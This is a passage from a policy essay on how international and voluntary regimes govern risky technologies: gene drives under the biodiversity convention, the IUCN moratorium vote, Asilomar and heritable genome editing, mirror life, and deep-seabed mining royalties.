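In the wild, a drive that harms its carriers would spread more slowly, and mutations at the cutting site could stop it. But a harmful drive can still spread through a population. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported on a drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile if they inherit two copies. It spread through caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed.

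By the same arithmetic, borders offer little protection. If stray mosquitoes carry the drive into a neighbouring country and it reaches one gene copy in 10,000 there, it needs only seven more generations to reach 1% and another ten to take over, because its share grows about 1.9-fold each generation while it is rare. Starting from a share a hundred times smaller delays the drive by a few months. Some researchers are working on drives that fade out or spread only above a threshold frequency, which would be easier to keep in one place. With a self-sustaining drive, the first country to approve a release could decide for every country in the species' range, much like the single nation that sprays aerosols in the example by Bostrom and colleagues.

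The main hope for gene drives is to control malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children under five. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to the insecticides on bed nets. A drive could shrink the population of *Anopheles gambiae*, the main carrier in much of Africa, or make the mosquitoes unable to transmit the parasite. Residents would not have to buy, install or replace anything, which is a large advantage in poor villages but also means that they could not opt out.

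### A protocol written for shipments

The Convention's rules for engineered organisms are in the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which took effect in 2003 and has more than 170 parties. The protocol covers living modified organisms, meaning living things with a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology.

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a laboratory in one party needs the "advance informed agreement" of another party before it first ships modified mosquitoes there for release. The laboratory or its government must notify the importing country's authority in writing. The authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. If the authority does not reply, that does not count as consent. It must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment, which it can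 require the exporter to carry out and pay for.

The precautionary clause allows a country to restrict or refuse an import even when the extent of the harm is scientifically uncertain. It does not require a refusal, so two neighbouring countries can lawfully reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

This works reasonably well for shipments of seeds, but when a mosquito flies across a border there is no exporter and no shipment for an authority to refuse. Neighbouring countries must rely on a weaker article about unintentional movements. It obliges a government to notify and consult affected states once it learns of a release that could cross the border and do significant harm, but it gives those states no veto. It is also unclear whether a crossing counts as "unintentional" if the government that approved the release expected it.

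Risk assessment is also difficult because an authority normally studies the place where an organism will live, but a drive could spread anywhere the species lives, including countries with their own authorities. Developers of engineered crops can monitor a small plot before planting a larger one. With a self-sustaining drive, the first open trial might become the full release, though using an isolated island would reduce that risk. The Protocol lets a country change its decision when new evidence appears, but the country could not recall mosquitoes that had already been released.

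### From calls for a moratorium to decision 14/19

Gene drives came onto the agenda as part of synthetic biology, a broad term for the design and redesign of living things. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) traces this to an appendix to an annex of a 2006 decision, in which the parties asked their scientific advisers to identify new and emerging issues. ETC Group, which campaigned for a moratorium on releasing synthetically modified organisms, reported that by 2014 many diplomats had instructions to seek one. The group named Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom as the main opponents, and African, Asian, Caribbean and Latin American countries as supporters.

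At the 2016 conference in Cancún, campaigners called for a moratorium on gene drives. Some countries supported it, but the final agreement only urged caution. Its text, reproduced in InforMEA's *Synthetic biology*, notes that an earlier call for precaution "can also apply" to some organisms with gene drives. Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* quotes Andrea Crisanti, one of the Imperial College researchers, who was relieved because he had feared that a moratorium would scare away funders and prevent field tests. That year the Protocol's parties also blocked new guidance on assessing the risks, to the dismay of a scientist quoted by ETC Group.

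The campaigners tried again in Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2018. The result was decision 14/19, which is still the main global text on the subject. The parties recognised that research, analysis and perhaps specific guidance were needed before anyone considered a release, as IP-Watch (2018) reported on the day. They then called on all governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only when:

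- scientifically sound risk assessments have been carried out case by case
- measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate
- the consent, or "approval and involvement", of potentially affected Indigenous peoples and local communities has been "sought or obtained", where appropriate and in line with national law

The last condition shows how the need for consensus shapes a text. Governments disagreed about whether consent had to be obtained or only sought, and the word "or" let them accept the same sentence.

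Both camps claimed the decision as a victory. In Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction*, Jim Thomas of ETC Group says it lets local communities "step on the brakes". An observer from another non-profit added that responsible states would wait for the risk guidance, which would take years and so cause further delay. The title of the Legal Planet article reflects the opposite reading.

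The second reading is closer to the text. Decisions of the conference are not binding in themselves, and this one contains no ban and lets each government decide whether it has met the conditions. But it goes further than the 2016 text, because the conditions cover small experiments and mention consent. No government is known to have approved the release of a gene-drive organism since 2018, but it is hard to tell whether the decision is the reason, because no developer seems to have been ready to apply for approval.

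Consensus also favours existing law. Because there is no global ban, each country may approve gene drive releases under its own law, and a few objectors were enough to block a moratorium that would have changed this. If the Convention had started with a ban, a few objectors could likewise have prevented its removal.

The risk guidance took six years and was adopted in November 2024. In its *Outcome Statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which represents supporters of the research, welcomed the adoption as a turning point. By then the argument had indeed shifted from whether to allow releases to how to assess them. The guidance is voluntary and does not change the rights of neighbouring countries.

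The parties returned to the subject in Yerevan in October 2026. They adopted one decision on synthetic biology and another on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Neither was a major result of the conference. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) has sections on finance, subsidies and payments for genetic data but none on synthetic biology. Its reporters would almost certainly have covered a moratorium, so the parties are unlikely to have adopted one. The Yerevan meeting finished its work, unlike the previous conference in Colombia, which ran so late that it lost its quorum and had to resume in Rome months later.

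### A moratorium that lost by one vote

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) settles such disputes by majority vote of its members. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025), its roughly 1,500 members include 92 states, over 110 government agencies, more than 1,200 non-governmental organisations and 39 Indigenous peoples' organisations. A motion needs separate majorities among the government members and the other members. At the IUCN congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members considered two motions on synthetic biology.

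Motion 087 proposed IUCN's first policy on synthetic biology, under which members would judge each application case by case. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) describes four years of drafting, with a citizens' assembly and more than 800 reviewer comments. Revive & Restore funds genetic projects in conservation and lobbied for the motion. Members adopted the motion on 14 October with 88% in favour.

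Motion 133 asked for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems. In Save Our Seeds' *No “Undo Button” for Nature* (2025), more than 90 organisations urged IUCN members to support a moratorium until questions about environmental effects and gaps in regulation were answered. Supporters softened the demand in one draft, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), which called on members to "only consider" releases under certain conditions, wording close to that of decision 14/19.

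The debate on 15 October partly turned on what that decision meant. Minderoo, an Australian foundation, argued that the motion was out of order because a moratorium would contradict governments' obligations under decision 14/19. This was a bold argument, since the decision creates no binding obligations and nothing in it forbids a country to refuse releases. Members from Germany, Benin, Canada and Switzerland disputed it, and a narrow vote closed the debate. Members then approved five amendments and rejected the amended motion by a single vote, according to NBC News' *Should scientists be allowed to edit the genes of wild animals?*

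Beyond GM (2025), a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, reported that many people saw the outcome as a betrayal of conservation's first principles. The vote counts suggest that members were less polarised than that. If the same members voted on both days and about half of them supported the moratorium, at least 38% must have voted for both motions. Many members apparently saw no contradiction between judging each case on its merits and pausing releases until the rules are ready.

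Majority voting at IUCN produced clear decisions in two days, after consensus had failed to produce any in a decade. But IUCN's decisions do not bind governments, so its members had less to lose from being outvoted than they would have had in a treaty body. Jessica Owley, a law professor interviewed by NBC News, expects the policy to matter anyway, because governments listen to IUCN and its language may end up in law.

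### Whose consent counts

Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College and funded largely by American philanthropy, worked for more than a decade to develop gene-drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. It began with strains that carry no gene drive. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa. In August 2025, with approval from the national biosafety agency, it released a second strain, designed to produce mostly male offspring. Within two weeks the military government ordered the project to stop all work in the country and announced that the remaining samples would be destroyed. Local campaigners had long demanded an end to the project, and the government was growing hostile to Western-funded organisations.

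Burkina Faso's government, acting alone, stopped the project in days, which shows how much power remains at the national level. The order could work because these mosquitoes carried no gene drive and would die out on their own. If the project had already released a self-sustaining drive, the government could have closed the laboratory, but withdrawing its consent would not have stopped the drive from spreading.

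African governments have no common position. In 2018 an African Union expert panel recommended investing in gene drives against malaria because Africa carries most of the disease's burden. *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course* (2025), a feature in the Ghanaian Times, likewise welcomed case-by-case decisions as a way to address urgent public health problems. People who make this argument often add that campaigners from countries without malaria suffer none of the harm from waiting. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a pause while no drive is ready for release, unless the pause also stops laboratory work and small trials, as Crisanti feared.

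Opponents ask who chose this solution. In Buffalo's Fire's *IUCN supports synthetic biology despite Indigenous opposition* (2025), the journalist Spotted Elk reports that Indigenous-led groups lobbied for the IUCN moratorium alongside farming and beekeeping organisations. They want consultation policies and ethical standards in place before anyone uses the technology. In the same article, Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth says no data suggest that releases could be safe. This is true almost by definition for the open environment, because nobody has released a gene drive there. Cage studies and ecological surveys provide some evidence, though much of it comes from scientists who work with the developers.

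People who agree that consent is necessary still disagree about whose consent is needed. Requiring individual consent, as in a drug trial, would give every resident a veto, and at least one will almost always refuse. Researchers have therefore asked villages to agree collectively, through meetings and local leaders, but this can leave out women or anyone afraid to contradict a chief. A village can also consent only for its own residents, although a drive released there could reach people several countries away. *Malaria control* (2026), an explainer from the news site SciDev.Net, describes gene-drive research as nearing Africa, with questions still open about who controls its risks, rules and use.

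The fairest arrangement would probably combine village consent with a joint decision by the countries where the mosquito lives. ECOWAS, a West African regional organisation, could host such a decision, but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left it in January 2025.

### The United States as an outsider

The United States signed the Convention in 1993, but the Senate never approved it, and only parties to the Convention can join the Protocol. American diplomats therefore attend meetings as observers, who can lobby but cannot formally block a consensus.

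An American laboratory that wants to ship gene-drive mosquitoes to Uganda would still need Uganda's permission, because Uganda controls its own imports and the Protocol requires its parties to keep trade with non-parties consistent with its aims. But if American regulators approved a release in Texas, the Protocol would not oblige them to notify Mexico, even though Mexico is a party. Mexico would have to rely on diplomacy and on the general duty of states not to cause serious harm across borders. Decision 14/19 addresses "other Governments" as well as parties, so its conditions are also meant for the United States, but only as a request.

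A moratorium under the Convention would have had the same gap, and it would not have covered one of the countries most able to build a gene drive. Australia and Canada belong to the Convention but have never joined the Protocol, so its notification rules do not bind them either.

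## Heritable genome editing and mirror life: pauses proposed by scientists

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Biologists had just learned to cut DNA from one species and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and nobody knew whether the resulting microbes could make people ill. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the two types of experiment the group wanted to stop. One was giving bacteria a kind of resistance gene they did not already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange.

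Berg's group had no authority over anyone, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. Governments had no part in it, so no one had to negotiate a consensus text or ratify a treaty.

### Asilomar and its four levels

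The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

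| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating a harmful organism | Gloves, negative air pressure, host microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
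| High | Possibly severe harm to people or ecosystems | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested host microbes |

An agreement was possible in large part because participants realised that they could engineer bacteria that barely survive outside a laboratory, which might make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. A few experiments remained off limits for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make harmful products.

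Berg and colleagues expected some of their risk estimates to be wrong, so they wanted strict rules at first and regular reassessment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the statement into guidelines for its grantees, and it began relaxing them within a few years. Two decades later, Berg (1995) wrote that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. He concluded that the people who had seen no risk were right. By that account, the pause had few drawbacks and probably prevented little harm, though nobody could have known this in 1974.

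### What the organisers left out

At the opening session of the Asilomar conference, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out any discussion of biological weapons, although he called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for making them. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, describes how a working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for military purposes. The organisers dropped the proposal because some participants saw it as a question of free inquiry. The meeting settled for a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available.

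The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme, code-named FERMENT, to apply recombinant DNA to weapons. The claim that everyone observed the moratorium therefore covers only open, civilian science, and nobody could check whether other research complied.

According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the ethics of altering human beings had been the central question in the early 1970s, but after Asilomar the American debate turned to escaped microbes, regulation and the autonomy of science.

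Critics have objected ever since the Asilomar conference that scientists decided for everyone. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group critical of genetic engineering, sent a document but no delegate. Cobb quotes one member as saying that a lone critic among 150 people would have been "a set-up". *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) summarises an editorial by the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy, who suggests that the conference may have made scientists worse at considering public concerns around the world. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the conference's legacy as the idea that scientists can win the public's trust by governing themselves.

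In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments and appointed a review board of residents, most of them not scientists. After months of study, the board let the work proceed with some additional safeguards. It reached roughly the same conclusion as the experts, which suggests that involving the public at Asilomar would have taken more time but had few other drawbacks.

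### Treating a patient and changing a family line

The question of editing human genes returned around 2012, when the CRISPR tool made gene editing cheap and fairly easy. Doctors can now treat sickle cell disease by removing a patient's blood stem cells, editing them and putting them back. The patient can consent, and the change ends with that patient's life. Heritable genome editing alters an embryo instead. The change reaches nearly every cell of the future person, including the eggs or sperm, so children and grandchildren can inherit it.

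An edit can also reach some of an embryo's cells and miss others, which is called mosaicism. Testing one cell therefore gives little information about the rest. Older CRISPR methods cut both strands of the DNA. In human embryos, this has caused large unintended changes and possibly the loss of whole chromosomes, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026).

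Instead of editing, most couples at risk can create several embryos by IVF, test them and implant a healthy one. If both parents carry one copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all have it is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%. If one parent has a single copy of the Huntington's gene, the chance that all five inherit it is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Selection fails completely only for rare couples, such as those in which both partners have cystic fibrosis. It can also fail for couples who produce only one or two embryos, and editing would really benefit them.

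### Broad agreement, then three children

In October 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a halt to heritable editing and warned that the practice could lead to eugenics, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). Two months later the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers said in a statement that it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use, but they didn't say who would measure that consensus.

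The US academies went further in 2017 and concluded that trials might one day be permissible, under tight restrictions and only for serious disease. In KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017), the committee's co-chair, Alta Charo, summed up the rule as "No enhancement", which rules out edits to make healthy children taller or smarter. Marcy Darnovsky, who runs a watchdog group, doubted that this limit would last.

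In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics already had reliable ways to keep a father's infection from reaching his children, so the editing exposed the girls to risks for very little medical benefit. Chinese guidelines had prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. A court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. According to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), he is now free and continues to work on gene editing without government support.

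Several foreign scientists had known of He's plans. Some tried to talk him out of them, but they had no obvious body to alert.

### A moratorium, or just rules

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others, including Paul Berg and two inventors of CRISPR tools, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. Countries would promise not to allow pregnancies involving heritable edits for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted others for about two years, and found both a good medical case and broad agreement among its own people. No country could veto another's decision. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* notes that Francis Collins, the head of the NIH, strongly backed it.

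Baltimore, who had helped run Asilomar and chaired the 2015 summit, opposed the moratorium because he thought it would be too rigid and hard to lift once the science had moved on. Others pointed out that a voluntary moratorium would not bind people like He Jiankui, who had ignored the existing guidelines. They were right about determined rule-breakers, but most scientists aren't like that, and a clear rule makes it easier for a colleague, hospital or investor to refuse to take part. Baltimore's worry would be serious in a body that decides by consensus, such as the Convention on Biological Diversity, but the default pause in Lander's plan would have expired on its own.

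In 2019 the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked national regulators not to allow further clinical work on heritable genome editing until its implications had been properly considered. In 2021 a WHO expert committee published a governance framework with a registry of gene-editing trials and a confidential route for reporting suspect research. The registry depends on honest entries, and He Jiankui registered his own trial only after the twins' mother was pregnant. The reporting route more directly addresses the main failure of 2018, when people knew about He's work but had nowhere to report it. However, WHO cannot forbid a trial or inspect a clinic, so a national authority must still be willing to act on the reports.

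### Private money arrives

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence for safety, the small number of uses given rapid progress in other therapies, and the absence of ethical agreement. The statement has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*) and is meant to guide national legislatures. Its sponsors also have a commercial stake, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the market for treating patients, though this doesn't make their reasons wrong.

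By November, the scientists were repeating their call for a pause. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cited reports of "commercial efforts to normalize" heritable genome editing. Three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had shown interest in editing embryos for pregnancies, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Preventive announced nearly $30 million in private funding. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

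Tie showed reporters her New York laboratory in September 2026. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), she says that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis. That number overstates the need for embryo editing, because most of those families could select a healthy embryo instead. Origin is still testing its editors on donated embryos and other cells. Others are more openly interested in enhancement. Undark reports that participants at a 2025 meeting of about 100 investors, scientists and parents in Berkeley discussed engineering smarter and stronger children, as Darnovsky had feared.

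The science has improved too. Hunt reports on two 2026 studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, on human embryos in the laboratory. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist who had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier, now thinks it could become possible. Scientists still see significant obstacles, but if the tools keep improving, the safety argument for a moratorium will weaken and supporters will have to rely more on the ethical one. Smith and Hunt (2026) already make both arguments in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, where they raise concerns about eugenics and inequality as well as doubts about medical need and safety.

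### National law does most of the work

About 70 countries prohibit heritable genome editing. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since late 2015 from considering applications for clinical trials of it, through a spending-law clause that Congress must keep renewing. Federal money cannot pay for research that destroys embryos, but private companies may do such research in many states. The government has therefore given up the influence it had in 1976, when the NIH could set conditions on researchers because it funded them.

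Japan's parliament passed a law on 17 July 2026 to prevent the birth of "designer babies", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Japan already prohibited such pregnancies but had no penalties for them. UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* reports that penalties apply from 24 July 2027 and that basic research remains legal under ministerial supervision. The bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai welcomed the law but warned that people may travel to countries with weaker rules.

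The closest thing to an international ban on heritable genome editing is the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention, which forbids any intervention meant to change the genome of a person's descendants. It binds only about 30 European countries, and Britain and Germany are not among them. Because no worldwide treaty exists, a company could look for a permissive country, much as Bostrom and colleagues predicted.

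### A cell that nothing can eat

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life does not exist yet, but a mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made of reversed molecules, able to feed and reproduce.

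In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms, with an accompanying 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, some of them had hoped to create such organisms in the long term but changed their minds while studying the risks.

Their argument starts from the fact that living things recognise one another by shape. Immune systems detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and enzymes cut up foreign proteins so that the body can learn to attack them. Both might largely fail against a mirror cell. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not multiply in a mirror bacterium, and microbes that eat bacteria might get little nutrition from it. A mirror bacterium would find less food in nature, but some nutrients have no handedness,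 and even slow growth could be enough for it to spread if little killed it. It might then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Doctors could perhaps treat some patients, but no one could treat all the infected plants and animals in a forest.

Each step rests on experiments with mirror molecules or on general biology, since no one has observed a mirror cell. The effects might also partly offset each other. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers noted that reversed molecules could help a bacterium evade immunity but make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Adamala and her colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support work with that aim. They would still allow research on mirror molecules. They estimated that the capability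 was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

An independent review in 2025 by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Not everyone agreed that action was urgent. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. His comparison is a fair warning about vague bans, but mirror cells, unlike transistors, could reproduce. Deciding where to draw the line is harder, because some of the chemistry that makes useful mirror drugs would also bring a mirror cell closer. A ban on the last step alone is clear but may come late, while an earlier limit would give more warning but stop more useful work.

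In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who thinks nearly everyone agrees with the title. Ireland nevertheless finds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult. Scientists discussed it at a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris later that year, and in Singapore in September 2026.

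The anniversary conference brought together 300 participants from 25 countries, including ethicists and Indigenous organisations. It produced 27 "entreaties" on biotechnology, each of which needed support from only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) sharply contrasts this with the first conference. The 1975 meeting was much less inclusive but much more decisive, because scientists promised to restrain themselves and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. The entreaties are requests for others to act and don't commit their signatories to anything.

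According to KZ24, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios, and the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent their creation anywhere in the world. Suggested measures include funding bans, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and unusual biochemical components, and limits on AI systems that could help create mirror cells. These proposals had not led to an agreement between governments by early October. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids making mirror bacteria as weapons, but it does not forbid a university from creating them for basic research.

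### When a voluntary pause holds

The 1974 moratorium had a lot in its favour. Only a modest number of laboratories could do the work, and most of them needed public grants and wanted to publish in a few journals. It was also short, and everyone knew when the meeting to end it would take place. The arithmetic is that of the unilateralist's curse, with time added. If each of n laboratories has an independent chance q of breaking the pause in a given year, the chance of at least one breach within t years is

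P = 1 − (1 − q)^(nt)

If each laboratory has a 0.1% chance of breaching a pause in any given year, the chance of at least one breach among 100 laboratories over seven months is about 6%. With 1,000 laboratories and ten years, a breach is almost certain, and each laboratory's yearly chance would have to fall to about 1 in 170,000 to bring the overall risk down to 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a ten-year moratorium on a cheap technique is much harder to keep than the Asilomar pause was.

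Laws, funders and journals all work by lowering q. Journals had some influence even over He, who wanted recognition and never got his paper on the twins published. They have less influence over a company that answers to investors and expects to earn money from parents. Embryo editing also needs little more than an IVF clinic and skilled staff. Yet no births of edited children have been confirmed since the three from He's experiment. His prison sentence and the national bans probably help explain this, but the technique was also too unreliable to attract many imitators. It is therefore not yet clear whether the pause would hold if the technique became reliable.

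Mirror life is closer to the situation of 1974. Few groups could attempt it, they would need large budgets, and many of those most likely to try have publicly said that they won't. A voluntary pause backed by funders could plausibly hold for years. But a single failure could do far more harm than He's experiment, which put three children at risk and left governments able to respond by tightening the law. A mirror bacterium that escaped and spread might cause so much destruction that governments could no longer respond that way. RAND's goal is to stop everyone everywhere, but even the 1974 moratorium cannot be shown to have done that, since nobody outside the Soviet Union knew what FERMENT was doing.

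## Seabed minerals and genetic data: payments for using a shared resource

The debate over gene drives, edited embryos and mirror cells is mostly about whether anyone should go ahead with them, but states have argued more about who should be paid when it comes to deep-seabed minerals and genetic data from wild species. The seabed argument began in 1967, when Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that the few countries with the right technology might divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed treating the seabed as the common heritage of mankind, a legal principle under which no state owns a resource and states manage it together for everyone's benefit.

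Companies are mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese and lie loose on the seabed several kilometres down. The largest known fields are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

### An authority for the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies Pardo's principle to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. No country may claim any of it. All rights to its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority exercises them. A company that wants these minerals needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. The Authority must share its income fairly among countries, with special regard for poorer ones. It is the closest states have come to the international owner of uranium mines that American consultants proposed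 in 1946. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* puts the Authority's membership at 171 countries plus the European Union.

The drafters feared that rich countries would take the best sites before anyone else could mine, so they designed a "parallel system". An applicant must survey an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and give the Authority the data on both. The Authority reserves one part for itself or for developing countries, and the applicant may have the other. If an applicant offered one site worth $600 million and another worth $400 million, the Authority would reserve the first, so the applicant does best by dividing the area evenly. This incentive works only if the Authority can tell from the data which site is better.

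A country without mining ships can do little with a reserved site, so the 1982 text created the Enterprise, a mining company belonging to the Authority. Contractors had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy what it needed on the open market. A developing country mining a reserved site could claim the same right. Member states also had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

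President Reagan refused to sign the convention. His government objected to the forced sale of technology, the production limits, and voting rules that it thought gave the United States too little influence. No other large industrial country had ratified the convention by late 1993, when it reached the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect. Developing countries therefore faced the prospect of an Authority with no miners and very little money.

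A further agreement in 1994 cancelled the duty to transfer technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries must now buy equipment on the open market or form joint ventures. It also dropped the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, but kept the reserved sites.

The voting rules also changed. The Authority's Council has 36 members and tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it can decide most matters by a two-thirds majority, unless a majority in any one of four chambers objects. The main consumers of the metals, the main investors in seabed mining and the main exporters each have a chamber of only four members, so three countries in one of these chambers can block a decision. Mining regulations and the formula for sharing revenue require consensus. But if the Authority's technical commission recommends approving a mine, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds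 vote that includes a majority in every chamber.

Developing countries made these concessions, including giving up technology transfer, mainly to win over the United States. The concessions won over Germany, Japan, Britain and France. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

The reserved sites have not worked quite as intended either. The Enterprise has never mined anything. Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company to explore reserved areas, under contracts from 2011 and 2012. Both companies are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm. The two states gained a partner and a possible income, but most of the expertise, and probably most of any profit, would stay with TMC.

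### Exploration without a mining code

The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, and one contractor has given up its contract. The Authority has not finished the rules for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to complete them, and the Council missed the July 2023 deadline. The Council delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. No company has applied to the Authority for permission to mine.

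Members also have to agree on what a miner would pay. For the talks, consultants at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled a royalty of 2% of the metal's value in a mine's first years and 6% after that, which African governments considered far too low. A mine selling $2 billion of metal a year would pay $120 million at the 6% rate, or about $700,000 for each of the 171 member countries if they shared it equally and the Authority kept nothing for its own costs. Even a 20% royalty would bring each country only about $2.3 million. The Authority can give poorer countries more, and such sums would matter to a small island state, but a handful of mines would make little difference to most national budgets.

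A royalty on value is easy to check and produces income even in a bad year. A share of profits would bring in more from a rich mine, but the Authority would have to audit the company's costs.

Alberts and Alegría count 46 countries that want to hold off on seabed mining because it might damage ecosystems, more research is needed and rules are lacking. Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a campaign group's press release, lists Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom among them. The Authority has never adopted a formal moratorium, but the mining code needs consensus, so these countries can get much the same result by withholding their agreement. This would become harder if a company applied anyway, since the clause Nauru used requires the Council to consider applications even if the rules are unfinished.

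### The United States goes alone

All of this assumes a company needs a permit from the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relies on a 1980 law that Congress passed as a stopgap while countries were still negotiating the convention. Congress also created a small tax on seabed metals, to be held for a future international fund, but the tax expired in 1990. A company with an American permit would pay nothing to the Authority.

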